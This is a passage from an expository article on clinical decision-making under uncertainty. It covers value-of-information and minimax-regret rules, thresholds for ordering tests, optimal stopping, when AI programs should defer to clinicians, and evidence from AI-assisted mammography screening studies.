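If the mean of the risk distribution is exactly at the threshold and the distribution is bell-shaped, the expected opportunity loss is about 0.4 × (B + H) × the standard deviation of the risk, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the loss. If every plausible risk is on the same side of the threshold, the loss is zero, however wide the range. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) explains that this is because the best choice depends only on which side of the threshold the risk is on.

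Economists call the same quantity the expected value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as an upper limit on what new information could be worth, since information has value only if it changes a decision. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* applies the idea to prediction models by estimating the net benefit lost because the predicted risks are uncertain. No test could be worth more than 0.008 to Joan, even one that revealed her exact risk.

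### Rules that compare an interval with the threshold

When a patient's uncertainty interval includes the treatment threshold, the model's recommendation could be wrong, but that does not make the opposite recommendation better. If the estimate is the mean and B and H are right for the patient, overriding the model for this reason alone can never improve the average result. Maria's and Joan's intervals both include the threshold, and the model recommends against treatment for both. Treating them anyway loses an extra 0.04 on average in each case.

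It makes more sense to use the interval to decide who needs more attention. For a 10% statin threshold, Riley and colleagues suggest that an interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable, while a narrower one from 5% to 30% may not be. Their approach is better than judging intervals by their width, but it still gives Maria and Joan the same priority.

The rule can also miss patients whose expected opportunity loss is large. Suppose a third patient has a 98% chance of a 3% risk and a 2% chance of a 60% risk, perhaps because of a rare condition. The mean risk is 4.1%, so the doctor should not treat. A 95% interval leaves out the top and bottom 2.5%, so it excludes the 60% risk and does not include the threshold. Yet the expected opportunity loss is 0.02 × 20 × 0.55 = 0.22, more than 27 times Joan's.

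Another approach is to measure how much of the uncertainty distribution is on each side of the threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest that a split such as 60% below and 40% above might prompt a doctor to look for more information, depending on the clinical context. Maria and Joan both have this split, but Maria's expected opportunity loss is 40 times as large as Joan's. The context therefore has to include how far beyond the threshold the risk might be.

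The split can also mislead a doctor about what to do now. If 60 models estimate a patient's risk at 2% and 40 estimate it at 14%, most of the estimates are below a 5% threshold for treatment. But the mean is 6.8%, so the doctor should treat if all the models are equally credible. A majority vote ignores how far each estimate is from the threshold.

### Minimising the maximum regret

All these calculations need probabilities for the possible risks, and a doctor may not have reliable ones. The model may come from another country, or the patient may belong to a group missing from the training data. Dominitz and Manski use a method that doesn't need these probabilities. The regret of an action is the value lost if the other action would have been better. The doctor finds the largest regret for each action across the range of possible risks, then chooses the action whose largest regret is smaller.

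Maria's largest possible regret is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 if she goes untreated and her risk is 9%, and 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 if she is treated and her risk is 2%. This method therefore favours treating her, the opposite of what the mean implied. Joan's largest possible regret is 0.02 without treatment and 0.08 with it, so she should go untreated. The same answers come from comparing the threshold with the midpoint of each patient's range, which is 5.5% for Maria and 4.85% for Joan.

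If the doctor knows nothing about the risk, the range runs from 0% to 100% and its midpoint is 50%. The method then recommends treatment whenever the threshold is below 50%. If doctors had no information about women's ovarian tumours, the method would recommend operating on all the women, because the threshold for that decision is 5.9%.

Doctors usually know more than this, and even basic facts can narrow the range. Suppose 4% of all patients have the disease, and half of all patients are like the one in the clinic. The disease rate in that half can't exceed 8%, because a rate of 8% there would account for every case. The range is now 0% to 8% and its midpoint is 4%, so at a threshold of 5% the method recommends no treatment.

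The method's main weakness is that it depends on extreme values. In Riley and colleagues' example, a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% has an interval from 0.1% to 10%. The high upper end puts the midpoint at 5.05%, so a man with a 5% threshold would have a biopsy even if risks near 10% were very unlikely. A 95% interval is also the wrong input, because it doesn't cover all possible risks. Dominitz and Manski point out that confidence intervals play no role in Abraham Wald's statistical theory, on which their approach is based. Using a 99% interval could change the recommendation without any new facts about the patient.

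Minimising maximum regret makes sense when a doctor can state a credible range for a patient's risk but has no basis for saying which values in it are more likely. If there is good evidence that low risks are more probable than high ones, ignoring it will lead to worse decisions on average.

Dominitz and Manski also use regret to judge a whole procedure, from collecting data to choosing a treatment. They multiply the probability of choosing the worse action, over repeated samples, by the loss when that happens. In simulations with 40 patients, they found that a badly specified model or threshold sometimes had a lower maximum regret than with unlimited data. Predictions based on 40 patients vary from sample to sample, so some fall on the right side of the threshold by chance, even when the same model with unlimited data would put a group of patients on the wrong side every time. Making a model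 more stable can therefore make decisions worse if its predictions become consistently wrong.

### Good for a population, arbitrary for a patient

In earlier work, Manski showed that when either of two treatments could be the better one, a planner can minimise maximum regret by dividing identical patients between them. For a large group of patients like Maria, this means treating (9 − 5)/(9 − 2), or 57%, of them, which reduces the maximum regret from 0.6 to 0.34 per patient. A health service might accept this as a way of spreading risk, but each patient's treatment would depend on a lottery.

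Relying on a single model can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose two models agree about 900 of 1,000 patients, and each recommends treatment for a different 50 of the other 100. If the disease is equally common in both groups of 50, the models have the same net benefit. Either could be good for the population, but whether each of those 100 patients is treated depends on which model the hospital happens to use.

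The harm from this depends on how common the disease is among the 100. If 5% have it and the threshold is 5%, treatment gains nothing on average, so the untreated patients are no worse off on average. If 10% have it, treatment gains an average of 1 unit per patient. Each model then forgoes 50 units, and the hospital would do better to treat all 100. Two models can therefore perform equally well because their disagreements are harmless, or because their different mistakes lose the same amount of benefit.

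Barreñada and colleagues think benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model. They admit that this may seem paradoxical when its risks for individuals aren't trustworthy, but argue that scepticism "is not needed". They still want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when discussing treatment, and developers to be humbler about personalised medicine. They think the conversation between doctor and patient can be personal, whereas a predicted risk always describes a group.

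Their defence applies only to models that benefit the population, and a hospital can't assume that its model does. They measured usefulness on a scale where 1 is the maximum and a score of 0 or below means the model doesn't help with decisions. With 10,000 training patients, the median model scored 0.18, but scores ranged from −1.5 to 0.84.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) are less willing to accept the role of chance. They trained 50 neural networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image dataset and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer within each set of 50. The share of images on which the networks disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on the random seed.

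The 50% figure overstates the problem, because an image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others. The networks also differed more in accuracy than the title suggests. With only 156 breast ultrasound images in the test set, the main statistical test could not distinguish an error rate of 7% from one of 17%. A second test, which compared the networks image by image, was often better at telling them apart. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from the best network on this second test. Some of the disagreement therefore came from worse networks that a hospital with more test data could have rejected.

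The ethical complaint does not depend on those figures. Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, but can be wrong if the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary decision. Lockfisch and colleagues believe that patients have such rights in medicine, including the right to consistent, evidence-based treatment. They also argue that patients can't meaningfully consent to a decision if the reasons for it would change unpredictably under an equally valid model. They leave open how far these rights extend.

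The proposed remedy is to use several networks, accept a diagnosis only if they all agree, and send the remaining cases to experts. This shares a weakness with the interval rule. It would refer Joan as readily as Maria, because one network slightly on the other side of a threshold is enough to trigger a referral.

Averaging the risks predicted by several good models would remove much of the arbitrariness without referring anyone, and bring the estimate closer to the mean that the doctor needs. Some patients' averages will still be close to the threshold. For them, treating and not treating have nearly the same expected value, so the doctor can explain that the decision is close and let the patient choose.

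## When is it worth getting more information first?

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient can often order a test first and treat only if the result is positive. This is the best choice when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, which Pauker and Kassirer derived in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

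### Deriving the two testing thresholds

A test's sensitivity (Se) is the proportion of patients with the disease who test positive, and its specificity (Sp) is the proportion of patients without the disease who test negative. The test's cost, c, is measured in the same units as H and B and includes everything the patient loses by having the test, such as money, pain and complications. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) compares testing with each of the alternatives.

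Compared with treating nobody, testing gains B for every patient with the disease who tests positive and loses H for every patient without it who tests positive:

gain over not treating = p × Se × B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − c

Compared with treating everybody, testing spares patients without the disease who test negative, but it denies treatment to patients with the disease who test negative:

gain over treating = (1 − p) × Sp × H − p(1 − Se)B − c

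Setting each gain to zero and solving for p gives the two thresholds:

lower threshold = ((1 − Sp)H + c) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

upper threshold = (Sp × H − c) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

For Maria, H was 1 and B was 19, so her treatment threshold was 5%. Suppose her doctor can order a test with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and a burden of 0.1, a tenth of the harm of a needless treatment. Testing is then the best choice if her risk is between the lower threshold of 0.3/17.3, or 1.7%, and the upper threshold of 0.7/2.7, or 25.9%.

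Maria's mean risk is 4.8%. A positive result would raise it to 18.5% and a negative one would lower it to 0.6%, so the result would decide whether she is treated. She has a 23% chance of testing positive, and the two possible risks, weighted by their chances, still average 4.8%. After subtracting its cost, testing gains her 0.53 on average compared with no treatment.

The range of risks for which testing is best shrinks as the test becomes more costly or harmful. At a cost of 0.4, testing is best only for risks between 3.5% and 14.8%. Above a cost of about 0.67, it isn't worthwhile for anyone. Just below that cost, it is worthwhile only for patients near the 5% treatment threshold, where the choice between treating and not treating is closest.

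A test can't help with a decision if no result would change that decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, gives the example of men whose chest pain is typical of angina. About 90% of them have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that risk to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%, which most physicians would still consider high enough to start medical treatment.

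Even a test that could change the decision may not be worth doing. If Maria's risk is 1.5%, a positive result would raise it to 6.4%, which is high enough to treat. But testing her would gain only 0.06 on average, which is less than the 0.1 subtracted for the test itself.

The thresholds also depend on how accurate the test is, which doctors may not know well. The National Academies chapter lists 13 studies of CT scans used to check whether lung cancer has spread within the chest. Sensitivity ranged from 29% to 95%, and the false-positive rate ranged from 2% to 54%. If the sensitivity of Maria's test were 70% instead of 90%, the upper threshold would fall from 25.9% to 10.8%.

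A new test can change what doctors do even for patients whose risk hasn't changed. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that where malaria is common and there is no test, fever alone is enough reason to treat a child. Once a rapid test exists, the doctor first has to decide whether to use it.

### Learning the risk or detecting the disease

Maria's expected opportunity loss was 0.32, which is the most she could gain from learning her exact risk if the only choice is whether to treat. She could gain more than that from the test because it detects the disease itself, which even an exact risk would not reveal.

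The difference is larger for Joan. Her expected opportunity loss was only 0.008, but the test would gain her 0.53, the same as it would gain Maria, because their mean risks are equal. A free test that was always right would gain each of them 0.048 × 19, or 0.91, which is the most any test for the disease could gain them.

Once the test is available, Maria has nothing to gain from learning her exact risk first, because testing is the best choice whether her risk is 2% or 9%. Her doctor should compare her uncertainty interval with the testing thresholds of 1.7% and 25.9%, not with the treatment threshold of 5%. Many patients whose treatment recommendation is unstable without a test will have a stable recommendation to get tested.

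### Three kinds of more data

Doctors and developers can respond to an uncertain prediction by repeating a measurement, adding a new test or collecting more training data. Each reduces a different kind of uncertainty.

Repeating a measurement reduces random error in the model's inputs. If a patient's blood pressure readings vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 5. A second recording could also help with the electrocardiogram program that Hamada and colleagues tested. Repetition does not remove an error that affects every reading, such as sedation that lowers a patient's coma score. The doctor should decide in advance how to combine the readings, since repeating a measurement until it supports the preferred treatment would bias the result.

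A new test can reduce uncertainty about the outcome that the existing measurements can't resolve. For example, a scan might divide patients with a well-supported risk estimate of 50% into one group with a risk of 10% and another with a risk of 90%. But the new estimates may be less certain than the old one if few patients in the training data had the same combination of results.

More training data makes the model's weights more precise, which may help later patients. It doesn't reveal anything new about today's patient, and it usually arrives too late to help them, because developers need months or years to recruit patients, record their outcomes and refit the model. The only further information that can help today's patient is a repeated measurement or a new test.

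Most value-of-information research on prediction models concerns this third kind of data. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* describes a model built from 1,000 patients in the GUSTO-I heart attack trial, with a treatment threshold of 2%. Using the model instead of treating everyone raised net benefit by 0.0006 per patient. With the correct weights, the gain would have been 0.0011. The difference of 0.0005 is worth as much as avoiding about 25 needless treatments per 1,000 patients. When the model was built from all 40,830 patients in the dataset, this difference fell below 0.00001.

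That calculation evaluates the model, not the individual patient. According to the paper, it doesn't measure the value of knowing each person's true risk, which also depends on predictors the model leaves out. The result is an average over patients, so it could be small even if a few patients like Maria had a lot to gain. One could also use the refitted models from the calculation to estimate each patient's expected opportunity loss, but that wouldn't show whether a new test was worthwhile.

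In *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) built a model from GUSTO-I patients outside the United States. They estimated the value of checking it on Americans before choosing whether to use it, treat everyone or treat nobody. Checking it on 1,000 patients would gain an average of 0.001 true positives per patient. Across all US heart attacks, that is 806 more true positives a year, or equivalent to 39,500 fewer needless treatments. Studies of more than 4,000 patients would add little.

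A gain of 0.001 per patient can justify a study because so many people share it, but a test on one patient has to help that patient enough to justify its burden on them.

More training data may be less useful than knowing how common a disease is in the local population. *Artificial Intelligence for Caries Detection* estimated that more data for training a tooth-decay program would be worth at most 0.87 euros, while knowing how common decay was would be worth up to 6.61 euros.

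### When to stop testing

Doctors often order tests in stages, with the option of stopping after each one. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, compare the expected loss from acting now with the expected loss from continuing:

lowest expected loss = the smaller of (loss from acting now) and (cost of the next stage + lowest expected loss after it)

The calculation works backwards from the last stage, at which the doctor has to act. At every earlier stage, the doctor should continue only if the next results are expected to reduce the loss from wrong decisions by more than the cost of getting them. With one positive-or-negative test left, this rule gives Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds.

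Foo and Chang illustrated the rule with four existing datasets, each divided into three stages. They counted a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm, or ten times as bad in intensive care.

| Dataset | Patients | Information at each stage | Decisions changed by stage 2 | Decisions changed by stage 3 | Best stage to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 1: average cell measurements; 2: their variability; 3: the most abnormal values | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3 |
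| Heart disease | 303 | 1: examination at rest; 2: exercise test; 3: imaging and invasive tests | 10.1% | 12.0% | 2 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 1: glucose, body mass index, age; 2: pregnancies, family history; 3: blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin | 4.8% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Intensive care | 2,359 | 1: vital signs; 2: laboratory tests; 3: age, sex, type of unit, height, weight | 1.6% | 10.8% | 3 |

The share of decisions that a stage changes is a poor guide to whether it is worthwhile. For heart disease, the last stage changed 12% of decisions but reduced the average loss by only 0.008, because it produced fewer false alarms but more missed cases. For breast cancer, it changed only 3.5% of decisions but reduced the average loss by 0.056, seven times as much.

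For diabetes, Foo and Chang attribute the 2% figure to the second stage in their discussion, but their table shows that it belongs to the third. Their case for stopping after the first stage is also weak. The second stage reduced the loss by 0.009, just under the cost of 0.01 they had assigned it. A slightly lower cost would have reversed the conclusion, and the costs were only illustrative.

The third stage made the diabetes predictions slightly worse, raising the loss from 0.437 to 0.448. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, explains that an additional fact about a patient can't lower the expected value of the best decision, ignoring the cost of obtaining it. But this assumes that the doctor knows what risk each result implies. A model has to estimate those risks from limited data, and the estimation error from using extra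 measurements can outweigh the information they add.

The intensive-care result is harder to interpret as a reason to wait. The last stage changed 11% of decisions, but it added only facts that a hospital already knows at admission, such as age and sex. Foo and Chang acknowledge this and report that stage 3 was still best when they moved those facts to stage 1. In that order, stage 2 would already include every variable, so it isn't clear what stage 3 could have added.

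The intensive-care models were also badly calibrated. At the first stage, the average predicted risk of death was about 44%, judging by the reported distances from the threshold, but only 8.6% of patients died. The models flagged nearly everyone in the first two stages, with average losses of 0.918 and 0.911, which are worse than the 0.86 from flagging nobody. The last stage reduced the loss to 0.816, so much of its apparent benefit came from correcting bad predictions. The average predicted risk also fell by about three percentage points at each step. Foo and Chang see this as a sign that the later information was particularly useful, but new information should not change the average predicted risk if the earlier predictions are calibrated.

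Although the rule applies to individual patients, the results are based on average losses, with one stopping point for each whole dataset. They therefore can't show which patients should have stopped testing earlier. A patient with a very low or very high risk might need no further tests even if the average patient does.

Other researchers are developing programs that choose the next test for each patient. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) argues that giving every patient the same tests is wasteful because some tests help only certain patients. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026), which uses prostate cancer as its example, points out that doctors don't order tests at random, so the fact that a patient was tested is itself evidence about their risk. If a program learns from hospital records without correcting for this,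 it may misjudge how useful a test would be for patients who don't usually get it.

The order of tests can matter even when it doesn't affect the final decision. Suppose a doctor will treat only if two tests both come back positive. Böttcher and Felder show that the treatment decisions are the same whichever test comes first, but the second test is unnecessary if the first is negative. That favours starting with a test that is cheap, safe or often negative. Their calculation assumes that the tests make errors independently. If both tend to give false positives in the same patients, the second adds less information.

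### Waiting and trying a treatment

A doctor can also get information by watching how a patient's condition changes. *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting* (Driffield and Smith, 2007) describes patients who have regular tests instead of immediate treatment. Waiting keeps the option of treating later, whereas an operation can't be undone.

Waiting does harm mainly by delaying treatment for patients who need it. Suppose a month of observation is as accurate as Maria's test and has no other downside, but the delay reduces the benefit of treatment by a tenth. Waiting is then best for risks between 1.3% and 18.1%. If the delay halves the benefit, the range narrows to between 2.3% and 7.1%. A patient with a 10% risk should wait in the first case but start treatment immediately in the second.

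*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill, and that the treatment threshold changes as the patient improves or deteriorates. A doctor who waits should therefore reconsider both the threshold and the risk at each visit. It also helps to agree in advance on which changes would justify starting treatment.

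A patient's response to treatment can sometimes act as a test. Doctors who suspect tuberculosis may first prescribe antibiotics for more common chest infections. Divala, Fielding and colleagues explain in *Sensitivity and specificity of using trial-of-antibiotics versus sputum mycobacteriology* (2018) that this approach assumes patients with an ordinary bacterial infection will improve and those with tuberculosis won't. But patients with tuberculosis may improve because of a placebo effect or because the antibiotics cure a second infection, and patients without it may fail to improve because the bacteria causing their infection are resistant.

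The review *Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults* combined eight studies and found that failure to improve on antibiotics had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 73% for tuberculosis, though it concluded that the evidence was insufficient. A third of patients with tuberculosis would therefore appear to respond to the antibiotics. If a patient has a 20% chance of tuberculosis, failing to improve raises it to 38%, and improving lowers it only to 10%. A doctor who would treat tuberculosis at any risk above 5% would treat this patient either way, so trying antibiotics first could not change the decision.

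Trying the treatment can reveal side effects and often whether symptoms improve. This is less informative for preventive drugs. If a patient takes rivaroxaban for three months, the doctor may learn whether it causes bleeding but can't tell whether it prevented a clot. The patient can still stop a reversible treatment if it does more harm than expected, so it is easier to justify trying than a treatment with the same expected benefit but permanent effects.

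### The harms of extra testing

Tests can injure patients directly. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* gives biopsies and nuclear imaging as examples of tests that can be dangerous or uncomfortable. The harm varies between patients. The National Academies chapter describes people with a suspected clot in the lung who are allergic to the contrast agents used in the definitive scan. Many physicians would give them anticoagulants without the scan, even if the chance of a clot were as low as 5% to 10%.

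A test can also reveal an abnormality unrelated to the reason for ordering it (an incidental finding). Some incidental findings lead to useful treatment, but others lead to further scans, biopsies and anxiety without benefit. Suppose Maria's test produces one in 10% of patients, and the consequences are on average as bad as a needless treatment. This adds 0.1 needless treatments to the test's expected harm, and narrows the range of risks for which the test is worthwhile from 1.7–25.9% to 2.3–22.2%. The test is still worthwhile for Maria, but no longer for someone with a 2% risk.

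Testing can delay treatment, as watchful waiting does, and the patient may get worse before the result arrives. If the treatment is safe and reversible, the doctor can sometimes start it immediately and stop if the test is negative. This is most useful when the disease progresses quickly.

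## When should the decision go to a clinician?

Like a test, a clinician's opinion takes time, may arrive late and is sometimes wrong. A program should therefore ask for the opinion only when it is likely to improve the decision enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

### The deferral rule

At a predicted risk of p, treating has an expected loss of (1 − p)H and not treating has an expected loss of Bp. A program that picks the better action faces the smaller of the two. Deferral is worthwhile if

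min(Bp, (1 − p)H) > clinician's expected loss on this case + cost of time and delay

For Maria, H was 1 and B was 19, which gave a treatment threshold of 5%. Suppose the clinician's expected loss and the cost of involving them add up to 0.5 for every patient. The program should then defer if 19p and 1 − p are both above 0.5, which happens when the risk p is between about 2.6% and 50%.

This band extends from 2.4 percentage points below the treatment threshold to 45 points above it. Each extra point of risk adds 0.19 to the expected loss from missed cases below the threshold, but removes only 0.01 from the expected loss from needless treatment above it. A patient with a risk of 20% should have the treatment if nobody can find out more. But four in five such patients don't need it, and a clinician who can recognise some of them will spare them the harm. A rule that deferred only patients within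 two points of the threshold would not send these patients to a clinician.

In reality, the clinician's expected loss also depends on the patient's risk. Suppose the clinician is as accurate as Maria's test, detecting 90% of patients with the disease and clearing 80% of those without it, and that consulting them adds 0.1 to the expected loss. The deferral band is then the same as the testing range, 1.7% to 25.9%. For a patient with a 40% risk, treating immediately has an expected loss of 0.6, while relying on the clinician's judgement has an expected loss of 0.98, mostly because the clinician misses one in ten patients with the disease. A clinician who combined the examination with the predicted risk would avoid this mistake, because a reassuring examination would lower the risk only to 7.7%, which is still high enough to treat. But the examination could not then change the decision, so it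 would only add 0.1 to the loss.

### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

If the predicted risk is right for patients with these measurements, and the clinician knows nothing else about the patient, they can't expect to do better than the program. Deferring to the clinician then takes time and doesn't improve the decision, however uncertain the outcome is.

A clinician can help more when the risk itself is uncertain, but only if they have relevant knowledge. A specialist who has treated many patients like Maria might know whether her risk is nearer 2% or 9%, but this could reduce her expected loss by no more than her expected opportunity loss of 0.32. A clinician who examined her or asked about an unrecorded symptom might reduce it by more, because they could detect the disease itself, as a test can.

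Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, because a small tumour or an early illness leaves few signs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography program on past examinations of 115,973 British women and checked who had cancer within 39 months. The program flagged 91% of the cancers that human readers had found at screening, but only 25% of the interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screening rounds. Some of those interval cancers were probably invisible at the time of screening, so sending the mammograms back to a human reader would not have helped.

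### Learning to defer

The simplest rule defers to a clinician when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces this approach to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. Mao describes abstention as deferral to one expert, with the same penalty for every case. The band from 2.6% to 50% relies on this simplification. According to later work that Mao cites, a confidence cut-off is generally not the best rule unless the model is the best possible predictor.

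Learning to defer replaces the cut-off with a second model, called a rejector, that decides who should handle each case:

1. Developers collect cases with known answers, along with the answers that the first model and the clinicians gave.
2. For each case, they calculate the loss from the model's answer and the loss from the clinicians' answer, and add the cost of the clinicians' time to the second.
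3. They train the rejector to predict, from what is known before anyone decides, which option will have the smaller loss.
4. For a new patient, the rejector either accepts the model's answer or sends the case to a clinician.

The rejector can learn to keep a case on which the model often fails, if clinicians fail even more often.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested this on 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had read them, with and without seeing a program's output. For each of 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, the rejector chose between the program, radiologists working alone and radiologists who had seen the program's output. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers into a single "expert", which hides differences between individual radiologists.

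Choosing case by case among the program, unaided radiologists and radiologists who saw the program's output was 97.5% accurate and sent 38% of cases to radiologists. When one option handled every case, accuracy was 92.0% for the program, 91.9% for unaided radiologists and 92.3% for radiologists who saw the output. Ordinary deferral, which chooses only between the program and unaided radiologists, was 92.0% accurate, no better than the program alone.

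Uncertainty about individual patients may explain little of the gain. A rejector given only the type of finding, with no information about the patient, also reached 97.5% accuracy. Adding the program's output did not improve this, and adding general image features to the finding reduced accuracy to 94.4%. A hospital might do as well with a fixed list that assigns each type of finding to one of the three options.

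The size of the gain is also hard to explain. For a fixed list to produce this gain, the best option for each finding would have to make about a third as many errors as any of the three options makes on average. If the options differed that much between findings, ordinary deferral should probably have produced some gain too. Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary deferral overfitted the small dataset, but choosing between two readers for each of 14 findings leaves little room for overfitting.

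In two larger datasets, ordinary deferral beat all three fixed options, with accuracies of 95.0% and 95.3%, and the three-way choice reached 98.8% and 96.9%. But the researchers simulated the program and the assisted radiologists by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a rate that depended on the finding, so the simulation created some of the differences that the rejector exploited. Accuracy also counts a missed finding and a false alarm equally, so these results don't show which rejector would be best when one error is 19 times as bad as the other.

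A rejector may also become outdated if clinicians' performance changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies this with a simulated reader of chest X-rays whose accuracy varies over a five-day week. Because the reader is simulated, the experiment can't show how much real radiologists' accuracy varies.

### Routing in breast screening

Breast screening provides much larger tests. In many countries, two people read every mammogram, so a program can take over some of the reading. Four recent studies divided the work differently:

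- **Netherlands:** RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test on past mammograms led by Sarah Verboom. The program cleared or recalled women by itself when it was confident, and two radiologists read the other examinations.
- **Germany:** Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a program in routine use. It tagged unsuspicious examinations as normal and alerted radiologists if they had passed a highly suspicious one. Radiologists still read every examination.
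- **Spain:** In the trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the program alone cleared low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.
- **Sweden:** Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial in which the program decided how many radiologists would read each examination. Scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scores of 10 to two, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains.

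The table compares each approach with ordinary double reading. The Swedish figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial, cited in the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls or false alarms | Radiologists' reading work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 6.6, compared with 6.7 | 23.6 recalls per 1,000, compared with 23.9 | 38% fewer examinations |
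| Germany | 6.7, compared with 5.7 | 37.4 recalls per 1,000, compared with 38.3 | Radiologists read every examination |
| Spain | 7.3, compared with 6.3 | 14.8% more recalls | 63.6% less |
| Sweden | 6.1, compared with 5.1 | 1.5% false alarms in both groups | 44.3% less |

The Swedish trial is the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two approaches. Screening with the program detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. This result rules out a substantial increase in interval cancers, but the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance. The program also helped radiologists detect cancers, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from routing.

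The Dutch study is the most direct test of routing by confidence. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that, at the same specificity, radiologists detected more cancers than the program among the examinations where the program was uncertain. Where the program was confident, it detected 85.4% of cancers and two radiologists detected 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern makes deferral useful because radiologists did better on the cases they received and little or no better on the others.

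The best signal was the entropy of the program's average score for the most suspicious area, which depends only on how close that average is to 50%. If radiologists had been sent only the examinations with the highest overall scores, they would have had to read 91.1% of all examinations, compared with 61.9% under the confidence rule. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the confidence rule also let the program recall women by itself. The data came from one screening unit, and the researchers did not measure reading time.

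The German study gives an idea of what radiologists add when a program is confident. The program tagged 154,891 examinations as normal among women screened with its help. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women anyway, and 20 had cancer. For each cancer found, radiologists read about 7,700 examinations and recalled about 94 women needlessly. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless recall, this extra reading did more harm than good even before counting the radiologists' time. If a missed cancer is 200 times as bad, the result depends on how much the radiologists' time is worth.

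The program's alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, though a second radiologist might have found some of those cancers without an alert. The radiologists chose when to use the program, so the comparison with ordinary reading relies on statistical adjustment.

In the Spanish trial, recalls rose by about the same proportion as cancers found, and the recall rate failed the trial's test for acceptability. Both increases came from ordinary mammography. Detection and recall rates stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional breast X-ray. A routing rule may need different cut-offs for different types of scan.

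### How clinicians compare with the best models

Deferring to a clinician becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the clinician can find out something the model can't. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Google's program detected 54% of the cancers that were found over 39 months, while the first human reader detected 44%. The program's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

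Other programs perform worse. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a program and radiologists had similar sensitivities (83.6% and 84.3%), but the program's specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. A hospital therefore needs to compare its program with its own staff, including on the cases it plans to defer.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies in which language models outperformed physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests and recommending treatment. If a model and a doctor have the same written record, the doctor's review may now make the decision worse. Deferring to the doctor is easier to justify when the doctor can examine the patient or knows about circumstances that the record leaves out.

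Sometimes it makes sense for the clinician to defer to the program. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists with two to five years' experience in mammography to read 300 cases each. Letting the program decide the cases the radiologists marked as uncertain raised sensitivity from 54.8% to 70.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%.

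Much of the gain in sensitivity depends on how the researchers counted uncertain answers. Under their other method, the radiologists' sensitivity was already 67.3% without the program, and the rise to 70.5% with it could be due to chance. The specificity gain was also smaller, from 87.3% to 91.1%, but was still statistically significant. More experienced radiologists might have gained less.

### Escalation and limited staff

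Escalation follows the same rule as deferral, but uses the expected loss of the specialist who receives the case. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which two or three senior readers reviewed the cases of women whom the program would have recalled but the ordinary readers would not. The senior readers saw the areas the program had marked and had instructions to recall women even for subtle signs of cancer.

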